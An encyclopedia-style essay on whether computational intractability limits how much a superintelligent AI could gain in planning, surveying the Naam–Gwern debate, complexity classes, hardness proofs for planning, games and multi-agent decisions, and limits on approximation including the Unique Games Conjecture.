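# Computational intractability and the diminishing payoff of extra cognition in planning

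## The argument that hard problems cap the value of intelligence

Computational complexity theory studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with the problem's size. For many practical problems, such as routing a fleet of vans or filling a school timetable, nobody knows a method that is fast on every large case. Some writers argue that if most important problems are hard in this sense, even an AI system vastly more intelligent than any person would get only slightly better results. This intractability argument matters for forecasts of what very capable AI could do, because many of those forecasts assume that a large advantage in thinking brings a large advantage in planning, strategy and design.

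### The argument as its proponents make it

Ramez Naam, a science fiction novelist, published an early version of this argument in two guest posts on the novelist Charlie Stross's blog in early 2014. He argued against the "hard takeoff", a scenario in which an AI system designs a better successor, which designs a better one still, until the result far surpasses humans within a very short time. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Naam calls this scenario almost certainly wrong because most real-world problems "don't scale linearly". His example is computational chemistry. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing power now than when the field began in the 1950s, yet simulating molecules remains hard. An exact simulation requires solving the Schrödinger equation, which is infeasible for systems of more than a few electrons. Chemists use approximations instead, but even with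 the fastest of these, computing time grows with the square of the system's size.

The example conflates two kinds of difficulty. A calculation whose time grows with the square of its size counts as easy in complexity theory, and a thousand times more computing power lets a chemist treat a system about 32 times larger. Exact simulation is harder because the computation it requires grows exponentially. Naam's follow-up post, *Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye*, relies more on exponential cases. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern Branwen quotes the passage in which Naam lists finding the shortest route for a travelling salesman, simulating quantum systems and some kinds of protein folding, and suggests that designing a more intelligent mind may well belong with them. Hertling (2014) replied soon after the posts came out, in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*,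 and compared the question to Drake's equation for the number of alien civilisations, a series of probabilities whose values nobody knows precisely.

Nathan Myhrvold, formerly of Microsoft, used a similar argument to calm fears about jobs. In *The Myth of The Innovation Menace* (2018), he told a British audience that some mathematical problems are so complicated that they will always be difficult or even impossible for computers. He argued that intelligence is likewise a huge collection of tasks that vary widely in difficulty, so machines will outperform people at more and more of them while others stay out of reach for some time. He did not say that greater intelligence is worth little, and he expected machines to be smarter than people one day. Gwern objects that Go, one of Myhrvold's examples of machine success, is itself a hard problem in the sense complexity theorists use.

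Keith Adams goes further in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2026). He argues that "intelligence" has no definition from which anyone could prove a theorem, whereas hardness has one that applies to every possible program. Hard problems are so common in ordinary settings, he writes, that they will probably constrain an artificial superintelligence just as they constrain people. He would also like engineers to deliberately build barriers around AI out of hard problems, as cryptographers do when they design a cipher. Adams does not estimate how far people's current achievements fall short of the limits that hard problems impose.

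Another version of the argument, in the essay *many common problems are np hard and why that matters for ai*, locates the difficulty in everyday tasks such as seating wedding guests, scheduling a meeting for a dozen people, or packing a suitcase under a weight limit. A decent answer often comes quickly, but the work can grow exponentially as the standard for "good enough" rises. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, locates the difficulty in judging outcomes, because realistic decisions involve so many interacting variables that no physical computer could evaluate every combination. Heylighen infers that, contrary to many accounts of AI risk, AI systems will not converge on seeking power and resources as means to whatever goals they have. But by Heylighen's own account, animals pursue goals through evolved selection mechanisms without evaluating every combination, so the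 inference also needs a reason why machines could not do the same.

### What "hard" means

In complexity theory, a problem is a family of questions, and an instance is one of those questions. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. An instance is a particular list of cities with the distances between them, and its size, n, is the number of cities. The other standard example is 3-SAT. An instance consists of n statements, each of which can be true or false, and a list of conditions. Each condition lists three of the statements or their opposites, at least one of which must be true, for example "Ana works on Monday, or Ben works on Monday, or the shop stays shut." The problem is to decide whether any choice of true and false for the statements satisfies every condition.

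Trying every possibility works for both problems in principle. Twenty statements allow about a million combinations of true and false (2^20), and fifty allow about 10^15. A salesman can visit ten cities in 3,628,800 different orders, and fifteen in more than a trillion. The essay on everyday problems illustrates the difficulty with an afternoon of eight errands, which is a poor example because a laptop can check all 40,320 orders in a fraction of a second. Hardness in the technical sense concerns how the work grows with n, so it implies nothing about an instance this small.

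The work grows polynomially if the number of steps stays below some fixed power of n, such as n^2 or n^3, and exponentially if it grows like c^n for some c greater than 1. *Computational complexity for hype immunity* (van Rooij, 2026) gives the classical definition of a tractable problem as one that can be solved in polynomial time, which is a stricter requirement than being solvable eventually. It also describes a more lenient definition, fixed-parameter tractability, which allows the work to grow exponentially in some feature k of the instance, so long as k is much smaller than n and the rest of the work grows only polynomially in n. For example, if a method takes 2^k × n steps and k is 10, a machine that performs a billion steps a second can process a million items in about a second.

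In his survey *P ?= NP* (2017), the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson justifies drawing the line for tractability at polynomial time on the grounds that chaining a few polynomial-time methods together yields another polynomial-time method, and that the classification does not depend on the details of the machine. The line has also mostly held up in practice, since most of the polynomial-time problems that computer scientists care about turn out to need linear, quadratic or cubic time.

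P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class in which every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. 3-SAT is in NP because a computer can check a satisfying choice by reading down the list of conditions. The travelling salesman problem is also in NP when phrased as a yes-or-no question, such as whether a round trip shorter than 500 kilometres exists, because a computer can add up the distances along a proposed route. Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question is whether the reverse holds, so that computers could quickly solve whatever they can quickly check. Whether a mathematical statement has a proof of at most n symbols is a question in NP, and a practical method for solving NP problems in polynomial time would find such proofs and break essentially all the encryption now in use on the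 internet. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, but the question had no public solution as of late November 2026.

A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. Theorists prove this by showing how to turn any instance of any NP problem, in polynomial time, into an instance of the problem at hand. A polynomial-time method for one NP-hard problem would therefore solve every NP problem in polynomial time, making P equal NP. Both 3-SAT and the travelling salesman problem are NP-hard. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, meaning the hardest instance of each size. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method gets every instance of 3-SAT right, though one might still get nearly all the instances that people encounter. Heuristics, which are methods that often find good solutions without a guarantee, can therefore still be useful. One heuristic for the travelling salesman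 problem is to always go to the nearest unvisited city.

### What a thousand times more computation adds

If a method needs c^n steps on an instance of size n, then B steps are enough for instances up to size log B / log c. Multiplying the budget by s adds log s / log c to that size, however large the budget was to begin with. A thousandfold increase therefore adds about 10 when c = 2 and about 26 when c = 1.3. If the steps grow only as n^3, the same increase multiplies the size by the cube root of 1000, which is 10.

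For a machine that performs a billion steps a second and runs for one day, the largest sizes it can handle are these:

| Steps needed | One day's computation | A thousand times more | A million times more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^n | 46 | 56 | 66 |
| 1.3^n | 122 | 148 | 174 |
| n^3 | about 44,000 | about 440,000 | about 4.4 million |

Anyone who believes the world's important problems lie in the top row will expect little from a machine that thinks a million times faster. How much the extra speed helps depends heavily on c, the base in the running time c^n. Aaronson grants that a method taking 1.0000001^n steps would be clearly preferable, at any practical size, to one taking n^1000 steps, even though only the second is polynomial. With c that small, a thousandfold increase in computation would raise the largest solvable n by about 69 million. But he argues that such cases are rare, and that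 most of the problems outside P that people care about need c^n steps, with c well above 1, under any known method.

The formula also equates intelligence with the amount of computation. A more intelligent system might instead find a better method, which lowers c. Going from 2^n to 1.3^n raises the problem size solvable in one day from 46 to 122, while a million times more computation with the old method raises it only to 66. If P ≠ NP, no method can solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, but that does not determine how small c can get.

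### The argument step by step

Naam, Myhrvold and Adams each leave some premises unstated. Gwern, who rejects the argument, supplied them and set out the full version in eight steps, some of them mathematical and others claims about the world.

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve belong to hard classes. Gwern's examples include 3-SAT, the travelling salesman problem, training neural networks, proving theorems and playing Go. Mathematicians can prove that a problem is hard once somebody has defined it exactly. That most real tasks are problems of this kind is a claim about the world.
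2. Agents can solve such tasks only at small sizes. This is mathematics with conditions attached: it assumes that P ≠ NP, and that "solve" means finding the exact answer on every instance. Where "small" ends is a matter for experiment. Gwern's wording covers any task "in NP or higher", which is too broad, since NP includes all the easy problems in P; the step needs NP-hard tasks.
3. The best agent therefore solves only slightly larger instances than the others. This follows from the growth arithmetic if the work grows like c^n, with c well above 1, and if the agents use equally good methods.
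4. Solving a slightly larger instance brings only a slightly greater reward. This is a claim about the world, and complexity theory has no notion of reward with which to support it.
5. Slightly greater rewards have small long-term consequences. This too is a claim about the world, and it requires that small advantages do not compound.
6. An AI that became the best agent would therefore have only small long-term consequences. This is a deduction from the first five steps.
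7. If each AI has small consequences, all AIs together have small consequences. Despite its if-then form this is another claim about the world, because a great many small effects can add up to a large one.
8. AI as a whole will therefore have only small long-term consequences.

Gwern considers the reasoning valid but each of the first five premises questionable or false. Some proponents don't need the whole reconstruction. Adams wants to deny that a superintelligence would have godlike powers, and the first three steps would be enough for that. Replying to readers' comments on the everyday-problems essay, its author mostly agreed with Gwern and described complexity as a soft limit that applies in some circumstances. Gwern allows that much too, writing that complexity classes show at most that neither people nor AIs are omnipotent. The dispute is over the word "slightly", meaning how far beyond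 human performance a system could get before hardness stops it, and what the difference would be worth.

Critics have three standard replies. The first is that real problems have structure that worst-case theorems ignore. In *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), the theorists' blog Computational Complexity treats a proof of hardness as a starting point for trying other approaches, since good tools now handle many practical instances of 3-SAT's relatives and of the travelling salesman problem. The second is that approximation suffices. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) accepts that complexity theory bounds any superintelligence, but adds that in many tasks approximate solutions and heuristics perform very strongly with much less computation. The third is that people face the same limits, so a machine, as Aaronson remarks, would need only better heuristics than the imperfect ones evolution gave humans.

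## Proofs that planning and strategy are hard in the worst case

The intractability argument starts from the claim that most tasks an intelligent agent needs to solve belong to hard classes. Since the 1970s theorists have proved that many kinds of planning, game playing and design do, at least in general form. Nearly all of these proofs work by reduction, the translation between problems used to define NP-hardness. To prove that planning is hard, a theorist gives a fast procedure for rewriting any instance of a hard problem, for example 3-SAT, as a planning task with the same yes-or-no answer. A fast planner would then also decide 3-SAT quickly. Rewriting planning tasks as 3-SAT formulas instead would show only that planning is no harder than 3-SAT.

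As with the salesman's route, theorists replace "find the best plan" with a yes-or-no question, "is there a plan that scores at least K?" Finding the best plan is at least as hard as answering that question, because anyone who has the best plan can answer it by comparing the plan's score with K.

### Turning a rota into a planning task

STRIPS is a simple planning language from the early 1970s. A STRIPS task has a starting state, some goals, a set of actions and a list of facts, each of which is true or false at any moment. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which make some facts true or false. In a world of toy blocks, for example, moving block C from block A to the table requires that C is on A and that nothing is on C. Afterwards, C is on the table and nothing is on A.

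Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, gives a short translation from 3-SAT into this language. Take a Monday rota with three statements: Ana works, Ben works, the shop stays shut. The rota must meet two conditions:

- Ana works, or Ben works, or the shop stays shut.
- Ana does not work, or Ben does not work, or the shop stays shut.

The planning task follows from these by a fixed recipe.

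1. Each statement gets two facts, "settled as true" and "settled as false", and each condition gets one fact, "met". All eight facts start out false.
2. The goal is to make both "met" facts true.
3. Each statement gets two actions. One settles it as true, and the agent can take it only if the statement is not already settled as false. The other does the reverse.
4. Each condition gets three actions, one for each way of meeting it. The agent can mark the first condition as met once it has settled "Ana works" as true, for example, and the second once it has settled "Ben works" as false.

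The agent can reach the goal in four steps. It sets "Ana works" to true, marks the first condition as met, sets "Ben works" to false, and marks the second condition as met. No action undoes an earlier choice, so the agent can never set a statement to both true and false. The agent can therefore reach the goal exactly when some choice of true or false for each statement satisfies every condition.

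A formula with 100 statements and 400 conditions becomes a planning task with 600 facts and 1,400 actions, which a computer can write out in an instant. If P ≠ NP, no planner can always decide quickly whether such a task has a solution. Each action has only one precondition and one effect. The difficulty comes from having to make many commitments without knowing which will block a goal later.

The same technique applies to design problems. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and to get a given shape, a designer has to choose an amino acid and its orientation at every position along the chain. In 2002 Niles Pierce and Erik Winfree proved that finding the choice with the lowest energy is NP-hard when the total energy is a sum of terms for single positions and for pairs of positions. 3-SAT can be translated into such a problem. The protein has one position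 for each condition of the rota, with three candidates at each position, one for each way of meeting the condition. Each pair of choices that contradict each other, such as "Ana works" and "Ana does not work", adds one unit of energy. A design with zero energy then exists exactly when the rota is possible. This translation assumes that the energies can be set freely, whereas in a real protein physics determines them.

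### Plans that can run to exponential length

In the rota task no plan needs more steps than there are facts, so a computer can check a proposed plan quickly, which puts the task in NP. The task is also NP-hard, and the two properties together make it NP-complete. Full STRIPS lets actions make facts false again. A plan may then have to pass through a large share of the 2^n combinations of n facts, as a counter does when it runs from 000 to 111. With 50 facts, the shortest plan could have around 10^15 steps.

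Bylander proved that deciding whether a plan exists in full STRIPS is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Planning is in this class because a program can search for a plan by repeatedly halving the number of steps. To find out whether 1,000 steps can lead from one state to another, the program tries every possible state as the midpoint and checks whether 500 steps can lead to it and another 500 can lead from it to the final state. It checks each half the same way and reuses the same memory for each attempt, so the search needs little memory even though it takes an astronomical amount of time.

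The proof that planning is as hard as any problem in PSPACE works by representing a computer as a planning task. Facts in the task record the symbol in each memory cell, which cell the computer is reading, and the computer's internal state. Three actions carry out each step of the computer. The goal is reachable exactly when the computer accepts its input, so a fast planner could quickly answer any question that a program with polynomial memory can answer.

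Restricting the planning language does little to make planning easier. Planning remains PSPACE-complete even when each action has at most two preconditions and two effects. Bylander found some restrictions that make it solvable in polynomial time. One limits each action to a single effect and forbids preconditions that require a fact to be false; a slightly modified version of the blocks world satisfies it. Another removes preconditions altogether. He called the results "not encouraging for domain-independent planning", meaning planning that works on any subject without special knowledge of it.

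### Chess and Go on ever larger boards

Ordinary chess has a fixed board size, so studying how its difficulty grows requires a generalised version. *Computing a perfect strategy for n×n chess requires time exponential in n* (Fraenkel and Lichtenstein, 1981) uses a board of n by n squares. *Playing Games with Algorithms*, by Demaine and Hearn, describes the model as having one king per side and numbers of pawns, bishops, rooks and queens that grow with the board. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved that deciding who can force a win from an arbitrary position is EXPTIME-complete, meaning that it can be solved in exponential time and is as hard as any problem that can. Robson proved the same for Go under Japanese rules.

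The complexity class depends on how the rules stop a game from going on forever (Bläser and Czerner, 2026, *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History*). EXPSPACE, in the last row below, is the class of problems solvable with exponential memory.

| Rule against endless play | Chess and checkers | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Draw after a polynomial number of moves without progress | PSPACE-complete | No such rule |
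| Long cycles allowed | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete (Japanese rules) |
| No position may ever recur | EXPSPACE-complete | Open (Chinese rules) |

Banning repetition shortens the games but makes them harder to analyse, because a player must consider every earlier position. More than 40 years ago, Robson asked how hard Go is under Chinese rules, which ban repetition. Bläser and Czerner have shown that the game is EXPSPACE-complete if each instance comes with a compact circuit that recognises earlier positions. The question remains open for instances without such a circuit.

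The EXPTIME results need no conjecture, because computer scientists have proved that P and EXPTIME differ. Suppose that a fast method could predict whether any given program of length n stops within 2^n steps. A programmer could then write a program that applies the method to its own text and does the opposite, running forever if the prediction is "stops" and stopping at once otherwise. The prediction would be wrong, so no such method exists. A chain of translations extends this result to board games. Leonid Levin's *Fundamentals of Computing* (2020) uses a very simple one, "Linear Chess", which still takes exponential time to solve. The board is a single row, the two armies meet at one border, and a small table lists which piece the winner of each fight may put in the loser's place.

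NP-hardness and PSPACE-completeness are weaker guarantees of intractability. P lies within NP, NP within PSPACE, and PSPACE within EXPTIME. P and EXPTIME are known to differ, so at least one of these classes must be strictly larger than the one before it, but nobody has proved which. The rota task and protein design are therefore intractable only if P ≠ NP. Full STRIPS planning is intractable under the slightly safer assumption that P ≠ PSPACE. For chess, the guarantee depends on the rules. Tournament players can claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, and a generalised form of that rule makes the game PSPACE-complete, so the unconditional proof no longer applies.

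### Hidden information, teammates and rivals

A planner in the real world is seldom certain what its actions will do. The standard model of such decisions, the Markov decision process, lists every state the world can be in, every action, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each such move. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) covers the case where the agent always sees which state it is in. Standard methods then find the best course of action in polynomial time. STRIPS planning is PSPACE-complete even though it involves no chance, because the two models measure size differently. A Markov decision process lists its states one by one, and n is the number of states, whereas 50 STRIPS facts compactly describe 2^50 states.

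When the agent gets only partial clues about the current state, its best action can depend on everything it has observed so far. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved this version PSPACE-complete when the number of decisions is fixed in advance and smaller than the number of states. In *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) proved that if the process can go on indefinitely, no program can always decide whether a sufficiently good policy exists. When later rewards count for less, this limit applies only to exact answers, because an agent can get as close to the best value as it likes by ignoring the distant future. Madani and colleagues found that even the approximate version is undecidable when all rewards count equally.

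Adding a teammate makes planning harder still. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Givan and colleagues studied two agents who share a goal but each see only their own observations. They proved the problem complete for NEXP, the class in which "yes" answers have proofs of exponential length that a computer can check in exponential time. NEXP provably differs from P, so this result, too, doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture. The proof starts from a puzzle about covering an exponentially large floor with tiles that must match their neighbours. Each agent receives one location on the floor and must name the tile that goes there, without seeing the other's location. The agents can be sure of avoiding a penalty only if both answer from the same correct tiling of the whole floor.

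The difficulty depends on the agents being unable to share what they observe. In one of the two models that Bernstein and colleagues treat, the agents' combined observations always reveal the state, yet the problem is provably intractable. If the agents could share their observations at every step, for example by radio, the problem would become an ordinary Markov decision process, which can be solved in polynomial time.

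When the players are rivals rather than teammates, the usual goal is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. John Nash proved in 1951 that every game with finitely many players and options has one if players may randomise. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou point out in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* that NP-hardness is the wrong measure here, because the answer to whether an equilibrium exists is always yes. They used a class called PPAD instead. Its typical problem involves an exponentially large set of points joined by arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and at most one out. Following the arrows from a point with one out and none in always leads to an end, but it may take exponentially many steps.

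Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is as hard as any problem in PPAD, at first for games with four or more players. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng soon extended the result to two-player games. Equilibria are easy to find if P = NP, but nobody has shown that they are hard to find if P ≠ NP. The result also complicates the intractability argument, because a player who cannot compute the equilibrium faces opponents who cannot compute it either, and may do well simply by predicting them better.

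### Limits of the proofs

All these theorems concern families of instances that grow without limit. The standard chessboard has a finite number of positions, so in principle a large enough table could list the best move in every one. The theorem about n×n boards sets no minimum size for a program that plays perfectly on 8×8. Demaine and Hearn make this point about checkers, which is EXPTIME-complete in its generalised form, even though Schaeffer and colleagues computed that perfect play from the usual starting position ends in a draw.

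A large number of possible moves doesn't prove that a game is hard, either. Fraenkel, who helped prove the chess theorem, compares chess with nim, in which players take turns removing tokens from one of several heaps. Nim games of moderate size have more possible moves than chess, yet a short calculation on the heap sizes gives the winning strategy.

The theorems also don't establish how steeply the number of steps grows with the size of the task, and the gain from extra computation depends heavily on that. Translating a problem into a planning task often makes it larger. If a problem of size n that needs 2^n steps becomes a planning task of size n^2, the proof guarantees only that planning tasks of size m need about 2^√m steps. For m = 400, that is about a million steps, compared with about 10^120 for 2^m. Planning may need far more steps than the proof guarantees, but the theorem alone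 does not show this.

Most of the theorems above also concern exact answers. The result of Madani and colleagues on approximate policies is an exception, and Aaronson notes that for many NP problems, even finding a reasonable approximation in polynomial time is impossible unless P = NP. Other hard problems become easy under a looser standard. Bylander cites a proof that finding the shortest plan in the blocks world is NP-hard. Finding some plan is trivial, because a planner can put every block on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up, using at most two moves per block. In games, the theorems concern who wins if both sides play perfectly. Beating a particular opponent is easier, which is how programs became superhuman at chess and Go without solving either game.

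The instances that make a problem hard can be very odd. A reduction to chess builds positions in which groups of pieces act like the parts of a machine. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein did not study whether such positions can arise in play, but they suspected that two players would struggle to reach them from a sensible opening setup. Lichtenstein and Sipser (1980), who proved Go PSPACE-hard, acknowledged that their result does not necessarily apply to play from an empty board. Bläser and Czerner's Go positions can arise through legal play, though that does not make them likely. Bylander cites his own work in which most randomly generated planning tasks can be solved efficiently, under certain assumptions about how the tasks arise.

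### Whether most real tasks are hard

The first step of the argument infers that the tasks an agent meets are hard because they belong to hard families of problems. The proofs support this step less than the list of results suggests. Planning a walk to the shop is easy, even though it is an instance of STRIPS planning, which is PSPACE-complete. Nearly every task belongs to some hard family if the family is wide enough. A proponent would have to show that the tasks that matter remain hard in the narrowest family that contains them, and none of the theorems above addresses this.

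Bylander argues that intractable computations cannot explain intelligence, because "no intelligent creature has the time to perform intractable computations." People do plan, so they must be handling easier special cases or accepting imperfect plans. He expected research on general planning to split into the study of many special problems, each with its own efficient method. If he was right, a more intelligent planner could do better by knowing more of these methods and recognising more often when one applies, without having to solve the general problem.

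An agent can also make its planning problem easier by changing its environment. Gwern gives the example of warehouses that put white lines or barcodes on the floor so that robots always know where they are. In Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis's terms, this turns a partially observed process into a fully observed one, which moves the problem from PSPACE-complete to polynomial time. Some hidden facts, such as a competitor's intentions, are harder to make observable.

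A narrower version of the first step still holds. Even very simple planning languages can express hard problems, so a planner that accepts every task in such a language will fail, or take impossibly long, on some of them. This has been proved unconditionally for generalised games and isolated teammates, and it applies to a superintelligence as much as to a person. The proofs don't establish how often such tasks come up, and everyday experience is a poor guide. Aaronson notes that people don't try to solve search problems they believe to be hopeless, so the problems they do work on are a biased sample. Cryptographers also build hard instances on purpose. They try to make a typical key hard to find, so someone attacking a well-designed cipher can't count on getting an easy case.

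## Proofs about how close to the best plan an efficient method can get

A planner that can't find the best plan may still find one nearly as good, and most of the theorems on planning and games don't rule this out. Since the 1970s, theorists have also studied how close to the best solution an efficient method is guaranteed to get. Some of the main open questions were settled in the autumn of 2026.

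An efficient method is one that runs in polynomial time. The usual measure of how close it gets to the best plan is the approximation ratio, which is the value of the solution it finds divided by the value of the best one. A method has a given ratio only if it does at least that well on every instance. For example, a method with a ratio of 0.9 for loading a van always packs goods worth at least 90 percent of the best possible load. When the goal is to minimize something, such as the length of a route, the ratio is above 1, and a ratio of 1.5 means the route is never more than 50 percent longer than the shortest.

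### From nearly perfect to nearly useless

NP-hard problems differ enormously in how well efficient methods can approximate them.

The knapsack problem, such as loading a van under a weight limit, is among the easier problems to approximate. If every item's value is a small whole number, a program can tabulate the lightest way to reach each possible total value. Large values make the table too big, but rounding shrinks it. Suppose there are 100 items, each of which fits in the van alone, and the program rounds every value down to a multiple of one ten-thousandth of the highest item value. Rounding lowers any load's total value by at most 1 percent of the highest item value, and the best load is worth at least as much as the most valuable item, so the program comes within 1 percent of the best load's value. Its table has about 100 million entries. Cutting the error to 0.1 percent takes about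 ten times as much work. Extra computation is far more useful here than in exact search.

For the travelling salesman problem, the answer depends on what counts as a distance:

- **Points on a flat map.** Sanjeev Arora showed in 1996 that a polynomial-time method can come within any chosen percentage of the shortest tour. The work rises steeply as the tolerated error shrinks, and practical programs find near-optimal tours by other means.
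- **Any distances for which a detour is never shorter than the direct route.** Nicos Christofides found a method with a ratio of 1.5 in 1976. It joins the cities with the shortest possible network of roads, pairs up the cities where an odd number of roads meet, and turns the result into a tour. The network is shorter than the best tour, and the pairing costs at most half of the best tour. Anna Karlin, Nathan Klein and Shayan Oveis Gharan improved on 1.5 only in 2020, by about 10^-36. By 2025, hardness proofs had excluded only ratios below about 1.01, which left a wide range unsettled.
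- **Arbitrary prices.** No fixed ratio is possible unless P = NP. Suppose that a ticket between two of 100 cities costs 1 if a direct train exists and 1,000,000 if not. A round trip that uses only direct trains costs 100, and every other round trip costs over a million. A method that always came within a factor of 1,000 would reveal whether an all-train tour exists, which is an NP-hard question.

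One example of the set cover problem is choosing the fewest fire stations that put one near every district. The obvious rule is to keep adding the station that reaches the most uncovered districts. With n districts, this rule uses at most about ln n times as many stations as necessary, or about 7 times as many for 1,000 districts. Irit Dinur and David Steurer proved in 2014 that guaranteeing a noticeably better factor is NP-hard. If the budget instead fixes the number of stations, the same rule covers at least 63 percent as many districts as the best choice, and Uriel Feige proved in the 1990s that guaranteeing more is NP-hard.

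The maximum clique problem is to find the largest group of people in a network who all know one another. Work by Johan Håstad and David Zuckerman showed that, for any small ε, it is NP-hard to tell networks with a clique of n^(1−ε) people from networks with none larger than n^ε. For a million people and ε = 0.1, those sizes are about 250,000 and 4. Any one person is already a clique of size one, so an efficient method can guarantee little more than that trivial answer. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* shows that the closest vector problem, which is to find the point of a regular lattice nearest to a given point, is also hard to approximate efficiently, even within a ratio that grows as a fixed power of the problem's size.

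### Why approximation can be hard

The train example works because good and bad tours differ so much in price. A 3-SAT instance needn't have such a gap. Even if no rota can meet all of a million conditions, some rota might break only one, so a method that always satisfied 99.9 percent of the conditions couldn't be used to determine whether a perfect rota exists. To prove that approximation is hard, theorists needed a way to create a gap.

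The only mistake in an ordinary proof may be in a single line, so a checker has to read all of it. The PCP ("probabilistically checkable proof") theorem, from the early 1990s, showed that any proof of a "yes" answer to an NP problem can be rewritten in a longer format that allows spot checks. The checker reads a fixed number of symbols at randomly chosen places, however long the proof is. A correct proof always passes. If the statement is false, any supposed proof fails each check at least half the time, so ten independent checks miss the error less than once in a thousand.

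The gap comes from writing each possible spot check as a few 3-SAT conditions on the symbols the checker would read. There are only polynomially many possible checks. If the original rota is possible, some proof passes every check, so all the conditions can hold at once. If the rota is impossible, any supposed proof fails at least half the checks, and each failed check breaks at least one condition, so at least some fixed fraction of the conditions must fail. Telling the two cases apart is as hard as solving 3-SAT, so there is a fixed fraction below 1 for which guaranteeing that fraction of the best score is NP-hard.

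### Coin tosses and MAX-3SAT

Håstad found exactly where this limit lies for MAX-3SAT, the task of satisfying as many 3-SAT conditions as possible. Suppose an instance has 1,000 conditions, each on three different statements, and the planner makes each statement true or false by tossing a coin. A condition fails only if all three of its coins land the wrong way, which has a probability of one in eight, so on average 875 conditions hold. A program can guarantee at least 875 by settling the statements one at a time, each time choosing the value that would give the higher average number of satisfied conditions if coin tosses settled the rest.

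Håstad proved that, for any ε above zero, guaranteeing a share of 7/8 + ε is NP-hard, even on instances where every condition can hold (recounted in Brakensiek, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *No polynomial-time 7/8-approximation algorithm for MAX SAT, assuming UGC and P≠NP*). If P ≠ NP, no efficient method can guarantee even 880 of every 1,000 conditions on all large instances of this kind. Under the same assumption, a superintelligence limited to efficient methods could not guarantee a meaningfully larger share than coin flips satisfy on average.

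### Arrows and random cuts

In Max-Cut, a planner divides the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. An engineer faces this problem when giving each transmitter one of two radio channels, if some pairs of transmitters interfere when they share a channel. Tossing a coin for each transmitter separates half the interfering pairs on average. In the 1990s Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a method that does much better.

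1. The method gives each transmitter an arrow of length one, which may point in any direction in a space of many dimensions. An interfering pair whose arrows are at an angle θ scores (1 − cos θ)/2. That is 0 if the arrows point the same way and 1 if they are opposite. A technique called semidefinite programming finds the highest-scoring arrangement, to any desired precision, in polynomial time.
2. An actual channel assignment corresponds to arrows that all lie along one line. The best arrow score is therefore at least as high as the score of the best assignment.
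3. The method slices the space in two at random through the point where the arrows start. Arrows on one side get the first channel and the rest get the second. This separates a pair at angle θ with probability θ/π.

For three transmitters that all interfere with one another, the best arrows lie 120 degrees apart and score 2.25. Any slice leaves two arrows on one side and one on the other, which separates two pairs, the most any assignment can separate. In general, the method loses the largest fraction of the score when two arrows are about 134 degrees apart. Such a pair scores 0.845, and the slice separates it with probability 0.742, which is 0.878 of that score. The method therefore achieves on average at least 0.878 of the best possible score.

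For three decades, nobody had proved from P ≠ NP alone that 0.878 was the limit. The strongest NP-hardness result excluded only ratios above 16/17, or about 0.941, according to *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (Fei, Minzer and Wang, 2026).

### The Unique Games Conjecture and its proof

In 2002 Subhash Khot proposed a conjecture that would close such gaps. It concerns problems like a rota that gives each person one of 24 starting hours, where each condition fixes the difference between two people's starting times, for example "Ben starts three hours after Ana." Once Ana has a starting time, only one time for Ben satisfies the condition, which is why these problems are called "unique games".

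If all the conditions can hold together, the problem is easy to solve by trying each of the 24 hours for Ana and following the conditions from person to person. But if even 1 percent of the conditions are wrong, mistakes spread along the chain and the method fails. Khot conjectured that for any small ε, given enough possible starting times, it is NP-hard to tell instances where a share 1 − ε of the conditions can hold from instances where at most a share ε can. If so, no efficient method could guarantee that a planner meets even 1 percent of the conditions when 99 percent are achievable.

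Khot and three colleagues later showed that, if the conjecture is true, the Goemans–Williamson ratio is the best an efficient method can guarantee for Max-Cut. Prasad Raghavendra extended the result to every constraint satisfaction problem, where the task is to satisfy as many conditions as possible and each condition involves only a few variables. The same method of relaxing the problem into arrows and rounding them back would give the best guarantee for all of these problems. Brakensiek and colleagues point out that Raghavendra's theorem doesn't give the ratio for a particular problem, and that the general-purpose rounding method is far too slow to use.

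One of OpenAI's AI models produced a proof of the conjecture, which the company published on 6 October 2026. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, says it comes with a certificate for Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, describes the proof as a translation from 3-SAT into unique games that uses a new way of encoding answers and adding random noise to them. The noise seldom alters a correctly encoded answer, and any false answer that survives it must have a simple structure to which earlier theorems apply. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, told Aaronson that the paper was almost unreadable without AI help and called its code "some alien craziness".

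The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) also includes proofs that do not rely on the conjecture. They show directly that it is NP-hard to beat the Goemans–Williamson ratio on Max-Cut or a factor of 2 on Vertex Cover. In Vertex Cover, the task is to place cameras at as few junctions as possible so that every street has a camera at one end or the other. A simple rule achieves the factor of 2: pick any unwatched street, put a camera at both ends, and repeat. Every solution needs a camera at one end of each chosen street, so the rule never uses more than twice the minimum. If P ≠ NP, no efficient method, however sophisticated, has a better fixed guarantee.

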